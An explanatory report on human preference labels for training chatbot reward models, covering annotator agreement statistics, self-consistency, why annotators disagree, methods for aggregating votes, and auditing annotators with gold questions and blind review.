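HelpSteer3-Preference has the highest figure, 0.89, but it isn't directly comparable with the others because NVIDIA calculated it after dropping the outlying scores and the most disputed items. Such selection can produce high agreement even from random labels. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three of the tosses must match, so keeping the closest three always gives perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control for the high figure, but they also list the filtering among the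 reasons. *HelpSteer2* is more informative because it also gives the figure from before the selection.

The statistics also measure different things. The dementia-care figures of 0.52 and 0.59 describe the same labels, but Fleiss' kappa counts any mismatch as a full disagreement, while the version of alpha used there counts "tie" against "A" as a smaller disagreement than "A" against "B". The lawyers in JudgmentBench did not all read the same answers, because each comparison drew different examples of the same quality levels.

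A statistic for a whole panel can look far better than one for its members. Nine people rated chatbot responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). Their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, and the paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.996, which is the reliability of the nine raters' average. With r for the average correlation between two raters, the reliability of an average of k raters is roughly

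k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This gives 0.996 for these raters, but nine raters with a correlation of only 0.45 would still get 0.88. The panel figure is appropriate only if the developer will average nine scores per item rather than buy one label.

A trained model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. If 80% of experts prefer report A, two random experts agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks A agrees with a random expert 80% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its experts' raw agreement of 71.4% as a practical upper bound on how well a model could predict their choices, but a model could exceed it.

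### Scores or comparisons?

Developers generally collect comparisons rather than scores because they expect comparisons to be easier for people to make and more consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They had 33 graduate students label the items in two formats. In one, the students scored each response from 1 to 5 for "quality", a word the instructions deliberately left vague. In the other, they saw both responses, chose the better one or neither, and said how big the difference was. The same two students labelled each item in both formats, at different times and with the items in a new order.

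Agreement was about the same for the scores and the graded comparisons, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the comparisons. When the researchers turned the scores into choices, so that both formats had the same three possible answers, kappa was 0.38 for the scores and 0.40 for the comparisons.

The labels changed much more. A student's comparison matched the choice implied by that student's own scores only 60% of the time. Few items were strongly disputed in both formats. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats measure different things.

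They may be right, but the experiment lacks a control. Nobody labeled in the same format twice, so some of the 40% mismatch could be people changing their minds. Each item also had only two labels per format, so an item could easily look disputed in one format and settled in the other by chance.

They also found that dropping the most disputed items raised kappa for comparisons from 0.43 to 0.72, and they described the remaining data as high quality. Dropping disagreements always raises agreement, so this doesn't show that the remaining labels are better.

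Comparisons were somewhat more consistent than ratings in a study of images. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had panels of five annotators judge images either by choosing between two or by scoring each one. On the same 612 pairs, Fleiss' kappa was 0.37 for the choices and 0.31 for choices inferred from the scores. Panels made unanimous choices on 42.4% of pairs but gave identical scores to only 5.7% of images. That gap is much larger, but five people are bound to match less often when they have more options. Neither study supports a general rule that comparisons are more consistent, so a developer choosing between formats should try both on its own items.

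### When annotators disagree with themselves

Self-consistency is how often an annotator gives the same item the same label on different occasions. In the three-day repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators stuck with 74% of the responses they had called "much better" and 59% of those they had called "slightly better", so the paper used only strong preferences to train and test its model. However, the test had only 75 repeats, so the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points and could be due to chance.

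Ghafouri and colleagues, in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), make the broadest case that annotators often have no stable preference to report. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. They also reanalysed two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies in their own conversations. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the other dataset, in which 100 people recruited through Prolific each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

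Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to test whether each person rates consistently, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. To find them, they used software that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

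Next they examined 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, the response and the model were all identical but the scores were at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases by the most likely cause:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: put together on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
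| Measurement artifact: misread item or task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

PluriHarms tested whether wording alone changed people's ratings. For three pairs of prompts that it treated as equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person rated two requests for ways to override a reactor's safety systems 100 and 0.

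Wording shifted the average rating much more for some prompts than for others. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so the wording pushed ratings in one direction, and adding annotators would not have removed the gap. Although 22% of people rated two questions about finding weaknesses in software more than 30 points apart, their differences cancelled out, and the questions averaged 48 and 49.

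### How well the findings hold up

The researchers picked the 44 cases in the table because the scores conflicted. They acknowledge that the percentages therefore cannot show how common non-attitudes are. To estimate that, a reader would need to know how many identical repeats received similar scores, which the researchers do not report.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues count all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes and present this as support for their categories, but they had reasoned from the start that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The conflicting scores may instead reflect earlier parts of the conversations, because the researchers describe PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, and the 44 cases did not have to match on what came earlier. For example, someone who gave "You're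 welcome!" 100 once and 50 another time may have been scoring the advice that came before it.

The 19.9% for PRISM has a bigger problem, because an appendix shows that only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs involved the same response. In the others, a person had scored two different responses to the same or a very similar prompt, and one response may have been better. A second appendix reports 54.9% for a much larger pool of pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

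In PluriHarms, similar prompts were sometimes meant to get different ratings. Li and colleagues had an AI model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and up to two versions of the same starting prompt could enter the final 150. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of their seven pairs differed in harm, and in their appendix they treat a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction as the consistent answer for those four. Yet the 35.7% figure counts all of the roughly 106 ratings with such a gap as inconsistent, and they make up 44% of the 240 conflicts. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of ratings were more than 15 points apart. This is a better estimate, though it rests on only three pairs and on one researcher's view of what counts as equivalent.

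People do change their ratings, then, sometimes wildly, but these two headline rates are not good measures of how often.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The filter does not use repeated items. For each annotator and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

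inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance for the same number of that person's ratings picked at random

A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those above it. The researchers then simulated panels of five and compared the majority verdicts.

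The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves of the annotators, although the abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The 18.6% is hard to reproduce. According to the appendix, 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and another 11 flipped when the panels came only from the less consistent half. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two, but the paper does not give its denominator. PluriHarms also deliberately includes many borderline prompts, whose verdicts flip easily, so fewer would probably flip in ordinary safety data.

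The ratio can rise when an annotator distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones, so it may not measure inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts, ordered from mild to severe. Annotator P rates all five 100, and annotator Q rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. P's ratings don't vary within the theme, so P looks perfectly consistent, while Q gets a much higher ratio. P's average is also 40 points higher. A few annotators like P and Q would produce the reported link between consistency and strictness even if everyone were careful and would give the same ratings again.

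This happens because the scale has a ceiling, so someone who considers a whole theme very harmful rates everything in it near the top. Dividing by each person's usual variance deals with annotators who rate everything between 90 and 100, since their ratio would be close to 1, but it does not help with P, who rates other themes normally. The appendices try other similarity thresholds and adjust the 15-point rule for how widely each person's scores vary, but they do not test for a ceiling effect in the filtering result. The study's own data show how the end of a scale can create consistency. Two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6 out of 100, and 89% of people rated them within 15 points of each other. For the software questions, which were in the middle of the scale, the figure was 63%.

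Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to predict the ratio from annotators' age, gender, education, politics, psychological traits and experience of online abuse. None had a clear effect, so a supplier could not use them to screen annotators. In their model, differences between annotators account for only about 11% of the variation in the ratio, and differences between themes account for about half. The ratio is therefore a weak reason to remove an annotator. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

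They reply to the objection that people were just not paying attention by noting that the conflicts persist among annotators who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items sensibly. This is fairly convincing for PluriHarms. Li and colleagues excluded eight of 108 participants for failing any of three checks, and the rest gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly benign ones an average of 7. Still, passing three checks does not prove that someone read the other 150 prompts carefully, and boredom explains three different scores for "Hello" about as well as having no opinion does.

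They answer the objection that repeats cost too much by arguing that a small number is enough to be useful. In their example, five annotators each label 2,000 items at $0.50 an item. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 budget.

### How many items to double-label and repeat

Precision depends on the number of extra labels, not on their share of the dataset. Suppose 20 annotators will make 10,000 comparisons, 500 each, with one label per comparison. If annotators agree about 70% of the time, a reasonable minimum would be:

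| Check | Extra labels | What it measures | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second annotator labels 400 random comparisons | 400 (4%) | Raw agreement | ±4.5 points |
| | | Kappa | ±0.09 |
| Each annotator repeats 25 comparisons | 500 (5%) | The team's self-consistency, if also about 70% | ±4 points |
| | | One annotator's self-consistency | ±18 points |

The margins for agreement and self-consistency use the same formula as each supplier's accuracy in the 300-item pilot, with p = 0.7. For kappa, that margin is divided by 1 − pₑ, which is 0.5 when both answers are equally common. The team's margin will be somewhat wider, because one person's repeats tend to resemble each other. For the same precision, a project of a million comparisons would also need 400 double labels, or 0.04% of its comparisons, while a project of 1,000 would have to double-label 40%.

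Rare labels need more double-labelled items to reach the same precision. In the example of the 100 replies, the margin of error around the kappa of 0.33 is about 0.29. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 850 double-labelled replies, compared with about 320 for the preference labels, because so few replies are unsafe.

The last row of the table is the least reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one annotator's consistency reliably, but 20 repeats leave a margin of error of 20 points, so a score of 60% could come from a good annotator or from one choosing by coin toss. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 80 repeats. A supplier should use the 25 repeats to find annotators to check more closely, and collect more before removing anyone.

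The software should pick both sets of items at random, without marking them, and spread the double labels across many pairs of annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably a different session, so that people don't just remember their answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used a much longer gap and also swapped the two responses. Swapping the responses in only half of the repeats would show whether position affects the choice. That study also mixed in pairs of identical responses, which are easy to make and reveal which annotators are not reading.

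The supplier should calculate agreement, as *PairPref* did, before anyone drops outliers or settles disputes. It should report the result with the number of items, the margin of error and how often each label occurred.

The two checks are most useful together. If annotators match their own earlier choices 72% of the time and a colleague's choices 70% of the time, they would disagree almost as often even if they all had the same tastes, so collecting more labels per item will help. If they match their own choices 90% of the time but a colleague's only 70%, each annotator is fairly consistent, but they differ on what makes a good reply.

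## Deciding whether disagreement is error or difference of opinion

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to fast for three days. Response A is a long day-by-day plan with advice on salt and a list of warning signs. Response B advises against the fast and suggests seeing a doctor, all in two sentences. Of ten annotators, six choose A and four choose B.

The count alone does not show why they split. There are at least five possible reasons, and each should leave different evidence:

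| Why they split | What would show it |
|---|---|
| A slip | Annotators who see their own choice again withdraw it |
| An unclear guideline | Annotators read the same rule differently, and the split shrinks once its author settles the meaning |
| Missing knowledge | Votes move to one side after everyone reads a doctor's note on whether A's plan is safe |
| Differing taste | The split disappears when both responses have the same length and layout |
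| Differing values | The split survives all these changes, and annotators choose in the same way on related questions, such as how to climb alone |

*VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of how people judge the logical relation between two sentences, had annotators explain each label and later judge whether their own explanations were valid. The researchers counted a label as an error only if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation. This catches careless mistakes, but an annotator who wrongly believes A's salt advice is safe will stand by the choice.

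Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place tasks on a scale from those like counting the words in a document, where disagreement means that somebody is wrong, to those like identifying sexist language, where people have to draw on their own beliefs. Forcing agreement on tasks that depend on beliefs can produce absurd labels. Kraus and Kroll retell how one team defined television violence so tightly that its annotators agreed well, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

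The fasting question combines both kinds of task. The safety of the salt advice is a matter of medical fact, but annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should help an adult take the risk.

### What annotators disagree about

The most detailed study of split preference labels is *Diverging Preferences*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It covers MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each comparison. The researchers included HelpSteer2 items that NVIDIA had left out of its release because annotators disagreed too much. They counted a comparison as disputed if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the preferences were slight. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons met this definition, as did 24% in HelpSteer2.

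The researchers read samples of the disputed items and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. One item can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
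| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A response contains a mistake or is garbled | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. However, none of their ten categories of disagreement covers slips by annotators. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or take less seriously. The researchers also inferred the causes from the items instead of asking the annotators. If one response is much longer than the other, a reader can attribute the disagreement to length even when an annotator clicked the wrong button. Categorizing a sample of items the annotators agreed on would show how often the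 same differences cause no disagreement. The study is good evidence that annotators often have a sensible reason to disagree, but it cannot show what share of the disagreements were slips.

The study also found that a reward model trained on such labels treated strongly contested comparisons much like unanimous ones. The researchers trained the model on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, combined into a single label per response, and tested it on held-out comparisons. When annotators agreed on the better response, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. The gap was 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 points when most annotators had called the comparison a tie.

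On MultiPref, an AI judge also named a winner in 76% of strongly disputed comparisons and 73% of those where people agreed. In disputes where one response complied with a risky request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. If a developer's policy is that its chatbot should refuse whenever people are divided, the chatbot would lose points on such a test for following that policy.

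### How much background and country matter

Raters with different backgrounds might hold different values. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. The majority of raters disagreed with an in-house safety expert on 34% of the conversations. Most of these were conversations that the expert called unsafe and the majority called safe.

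*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) combines these ratings with others from India and the United States, for a total of about 250 raters. Neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to. Indigenous raters without a college education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but only ten raters were Indigenous, and the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71. Age had a strong effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. One passage links older age groups to fewer "safe" ratings, while the discussion describes younger raters as more likely to choose "unsafe".

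Preferences between chatbots also vary by region. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) ranks 21 language models by the scores of people born in 75 countries. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and LLaMA 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so chance may explain part of these shifts. All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards White, Western and educated people. Even within the United States, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others.

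Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on gender-related subjects. They report that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than a difference in points.

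People in the same group still disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 both among women and among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. If group membership explained most of the disagreement, these figures would be much higher.

The wording of the question can also change the gap between groups. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of AI-generated images, raters scored harm from 0 to 4. Average scores for demographic groups ranged from 0.77 to 1.20 when raters judged how harmful an image was to themselves, but only from 1.15 to 1.36 when they judged how harmful it would be to others. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of image ratings, found that women gave higher harm scores than men on both questions. The researchers suggest that women may be more sensitive to harm in the kinds of images that more often depict women.

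In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. The researchers deliberately chose a wide range of prompts, which limits the share that traits could explain.

A person's own past ratings predicted their other ratings much better than the group's averages did. GPT-4.1's predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points out of 100 when it was given 100 of the person's ratings, and by 25.4 points when it was given the group's averages instead. The annotators all lived in the United States, so these results do not show how much ratings depend on country.

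*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset that could help separate values from taste. It covers five countries and languages and includes several people's judgments of the same prompts, with their written reasons.

### What annotators are for

Even if a developer knew why the ten annotators split, it would still have to decide whose view counts. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three accounts of the annotator's role. On the extension account, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. On the evidence account, they supply information the designers lack, whether about facts or a community's opinions. On the authority account, they have a right to decide because they represent the public.

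Each account requires a different way of running the project:

| Account | Whom to recruit | What to ask about the fast | How to combine the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which reply best fits company policy? | Majority, and the designers may overrule it |
| Evidence about facts | People with medical knowledge | Given what you know, is A's plan safe? | Usually the majority |
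| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find A acceptable? | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Should the chatbot be able to give reply A? | A fair procedure, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Gold questions written by the designers make sense on the extension account. Agreement between annotators is a sensible check both on that account and when annotators provide factual evidence. Neither method suits the other two rows of the table, where a developer should expect annotators to differ.

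Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT under the extension account, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's 2022 project, which let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, fits the evidence account better. Mixing conflicting accounts in one project causes problems. For example, a developer wastes the effort of recruiting a representative panel if it then removes everyone who disagrees with its designers.

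One objection to the extension account is that it lets a few designers decide how a chatbot treats everyone who uses it. If the designers were wrong, good annotators would only reproduce their errors, as with any mistaken guideline. Coyne's best defence of the account concerns style, since a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. The account also makes clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

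The evidence account only works if the question has a correct answer. Even then, a majority is reliable only under certain conditions. If five annotators judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 68% of the time, but this falls to 32% if a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%.

Critics of the authority account can point out that nobody elected the annotators, and that the company paying them also writes the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne replies that an organisation can bind itself in advance, as governments do when they set up independent agencies, but acknowledges that AI developers seldom explicitly consent to be bound. Without that consent, a company could cite public input to deflect blame while keeping full control.

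Coyne recommends splitting the job instead of choosing one account for everything. For the fasting question, doctors could check the salt advice, the designers could settle the tone, and a representative panel could decide whether a chatbot should help with such a fast at all. Coyne leaves open how much each answer should count when they conflict.

### Six ways to treat a 6 to 4 vote

**Majority label.** When six of ten annotators prefer A, the developer records A as the winner. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the ten separate votes fit best when A's score is ln(6/4) = 0.41 above B's, but a larger gap always fits a single majority label better. A may also not be the majority preference among all annotators, since six votes out of ten are compatible with anything from 31% to 83% of them preferring it.

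An arbitrator can pick A or B, as under the Chinese standard. This can correct a slip or supply a missing fact, but if the annotators disagree about values, it replaces ten people's views with one person's.

**Dropping the item** avoids teaching the model a false certainty, but a developer that drops every disputed item will have little data on the questions where its chatbot most needs a policy.

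**Weighting by reliability.** *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The method estimates the true answer to every comparison, then calculates how often each annotator matches those answers. It uses these reliability estimates to improve the answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

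Suppose the six who chose A are each right 60% of the time and the four who chose B are right 80% of the time. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand and ties are impossible, the odds in favour of A are

(0.6/0.4)⁶ × (0.2/0.8)⁴ = 11.4 × 0.0039 = 0.044

The probability that A is better is then only about 4%, so the method reverses the vote and trains the model to prefer B. It also gives contested comparisons less weight in training. With the scaling constant set to 1, this comparison would get a weight of about 0.50, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

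The table shows results for the open model Llama 3 8B, trained on MultiPref with DPO. Both tests measure win rates against an older GPT-4 model, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for response length.

| Treatment | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators count equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Same, without the least confident comparisons | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO's inferred answers only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
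| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Another reliability method, *RE-PO* (2025), raised the same model's AlpacaEval score on MultiPref from 36.7% to 41.1%. RGPO did not always improve scores. When used with DPO on a stronger model, Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Part of RGPO's advantage may come from dropping disputed items. It classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, and left them out of training. Huang and colleagues also report gains on HelpSteer2, which does not identify its annotators. They treated whoever was listed first on each item as one annotator, whoever was listed second as another, and so on. About 1,000 people annotated the dataset, so those gains can hardly come from knowing which individuals were reliable.

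The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical tool rather than a claim that only one answer is correct. But the method still measures reliability by closeness to its inferred consensus, so an annotator who consistently holds a minority view will look unreliable. Win rates on general tests would not reveal this.

The developer keeps all ten votes and trains a reward model to predict each response's average score and how widely people's scores vary. The developer can then treat the fasting question as contested, for example by having the chatbot ask about the user's health first.

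*Diverging Preferences* used MultiPref to measure how often a model ranked a randomly chosen disputed comparison as more disputed than an undisputed one, where guessing would score 50%. A standard reward model scored 46% and the paper's own model scored 62%, while both predicted annotators' choices about equally well (66%). This is an improvement, but 62% is too low to rely on the model to classify a single item.

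Ali and colleagues found that training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority vote. But they had 5,475 individual ratings to train on and at most 1,761 majority labels, so the extra data may explain part of the gain.

Suppose five annotators under 40 choose option A by 4 to 1, while five older annotators choose option B by 3 to 2. The developer could train a separate model for each age group. But if age had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time, so the developer needs many more votes before dividing users by age.

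Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White and female participants improved by 3.4 to 5 percentage points more than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. The scores measured toxicity and emotional awareness, so they do not show whether each group preferred its own model. Individual ratings worked well in PluriHarms, so adapting a model to each user may be more promising than adapting it to a demographic group.

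### Minority opinions and careless clicks

A developer that treats every annotator who disagrees with the majority as careless will remove genuine minority views. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) identifies three kinds of crowd worker who depart from the majority: spammers, people who make occasional mistakes, and people who interpret the material differently. A good filter should remove the first two and keep the third.

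Common filters for unreliable annotators are bad at separating error from difference of opinion. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on the DICES ratings and on a survey of MTurk workers, both of which include known spammers. On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming everyone was honest. On DICES, two filters helped slightly when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters, but removing more than about 5% with any of the filters moved the average label further from the honest raters' average.

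The filters failed partly because they screen for erratic answers. Most real spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. About 60% of DICES ratings were "safe", so someone who clicks "safe" on every conversation will agree with other raters fairly often, possibly more often than a careful rater with unusual views.

Even the list of known spammers is open to question. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, so it is less surprising that the spammers they detected were repetitive. According to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, the researchers also investigated raters who disagreed with others unusually often, although they checked each case by hand before removing anyone. These removals may have excluded a few of the diverse opinions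 that the dataset was built to preserve.

The opposite mistake is to treat careless clicks as diversity. Suppose 80% of careful annotators in each of two countries prefer A. In the second country, a harsh quota leads half the annotators to click at random. The vote for A there will be

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

A developer could mistake this 15-point gap for a cultural difference and train a separate model to reflect it, when the difference is in working conditions. None of the above studies of national or demographic variation changed annotators' working conditions to test for this. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to tell sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

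Random clicking should affect every kind of item, including those with an obvious answer, while a difference in values should appear mainly on subjects related to those values. The developer can therefore compare annotators from the two countries on items with obvious answers and on hidden repeats before interpreting the gap. If the four annotators who chose B on the fasting question also reject garbled replies, choose B again when the pair is repeated, and give a relevant reason, their votes should stay in the data.

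## Auditing labels, annotators and suppliers

Suppliers check annotators before, during and after their work. Each check measures something slightly different from label accuracy, so an annotator can pass with bad labels or fail with good ones.

### Entry tests and gold questions

An entry test can screen out people who lack the necessary knowledge or cannot follow the guidelines, but only if it resembles the job. Katya, the Mercor contractor, was first interviewed on camera by an AI called Melvin, which asked specific questions about her résumé. For a later project, 凤凰网 reports, she joined an onboarding call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract, and worked until she had to sleep. An interview may confirm that someone knows about marketing, but it cannot show how carefully that person will compare chatbot replies late at night.

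Some suppliers therefore keep testing annotators during the work. The simplest test is an attention check, such as "What is the third word on this page?" *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that annotators easily recognise such questions, so they can pass the check and still do the real task badly. A gold question is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary item.

According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, a good gold question needs a certain answer and the same format as the rest of the work. To see why certainty matters, suppose annotators must match the official answer on 16 of 20 gold questions:

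| Annotator | Chance of matching each answer | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, clear questions | 98% | Over 99% |
| Careful, contested questions | 60% | 5% |
| Choosing at random | 50% | Under 1% |

The middle row describes questions like the one about fasting, on which careful people split six to four. The test would remove 19 out of 20 careful annotators. Lowering the pass mark to 11 would still remove about a quarter of them and would pass 41% of those who guess. *Distinguishing Question Subjectivity from Difficulty for Improved Crowdsourcing* (2018) makes the general point that a method that assumes one right answer cannot tell an annotator's accuracy from their preferences.

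Clear questions are expensive if experts have to write them all. A reward model can pick them instead, as one did for Liu, Cai and colleagues. On most of six public datasets, when the model judged the 10% of comparisons it was most confident about, its choice matched the human label over 90% of the time. Some of these answers will still be wrong. If 5% were, a careful annotator who saw 20 of them would have a 64% chance of meeting at least one wrong answer. The researchers sensibly suggest that experts check the list. The experts should also check whether the answers share a bias, because if the reward model favours long replies, annotators who don't could lose marks for it.

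*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels the annotator provides. For 500 labels that is about 22 questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 13 points for an annotator who gets 90% right. With 100 questions, the margin would be about six points. The supplier also needs a large pool of gold questions, because workers recognise repeated ones and flag them.

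A perfect score on questions with clear answers shows only that an annotator was paying attention. It is weak evidence of how well they judge close comparisons, which may make up most of the work.

### Blind relabelling and layers of review

In blind relabelling, a second annotator judges an item without seeing the first label. In ordinary review, the reviewer sees the label and approves or corrects it. Review is quicker, but seeing the first label may sway the reviewer towards agreeing with it.

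If one annotator mislabels 20 of 100 comparisons that have clear answers, a second annotator who is right 80% of the time, working without seeing the first one's labels, would disagree with 16 of the 20 wrong labels and, by mistake, with 16 of the 80 right ones. An arbitrator would then settle 32 disputes. Four errors would go unnoticed because both annotators made them, and more would if the two shared a bias.

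Now suppose a reviewer of the same ability sees the first label, accepts half the labels at a glance and judges the rest properly. This reviewer would dispute eight wrong labels and eight right ones. The weaker check would make the data look better by raising agreement from 68% to 84%, but it would also raise the number of unnoticed errors from four to 12.

There are good reasons to expect reviewers to behave like this. Psychologists have found that people's estimates drift towards a figure they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Approving a label also usually takes one click, while rejecting it may require an explanation. The size of the effect on preference labels is unknown. In the surgical-image study, reviewers left most of the severe errors in place, which fits this explanation, but they may instead have lacked time or skill.

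A supplier can measure the effect by hiding the first label from a random half of its reviewers. It can also plant labels it knows are wrong and count how many of them the reviewers catch.

Adding more layers of checking helps only if each one involves a fresh judgement. 中国电子商会's *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft guideline from a Chinese electronics trade association, sets out three layers. The first checks every item for completeness. The second covers at least 30% of highly sensitive data and 15% of ordinary personal or government data, and requires 98% accuracy. The final layer covers at least 5%. The draft sets no share in the second layer for public text without personal information, so many preference labels could go through with little more than a completeness check. Its quality targets are also inconsistent, since elsewhere it suggests an error rate of 0.1%, 20 times stricter than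 98% accuracy.

Annotators who work separately often agree on only 60% to 70% of preference comparisons, so a reviewer who judged each pair independently would reject about a third of the labels. A supplier can reach a 98% target if reviewers reject only clear mistakes or if they approve almost anything, so the target may encourage reviewers to let bad labels through.

### Watching annotators work

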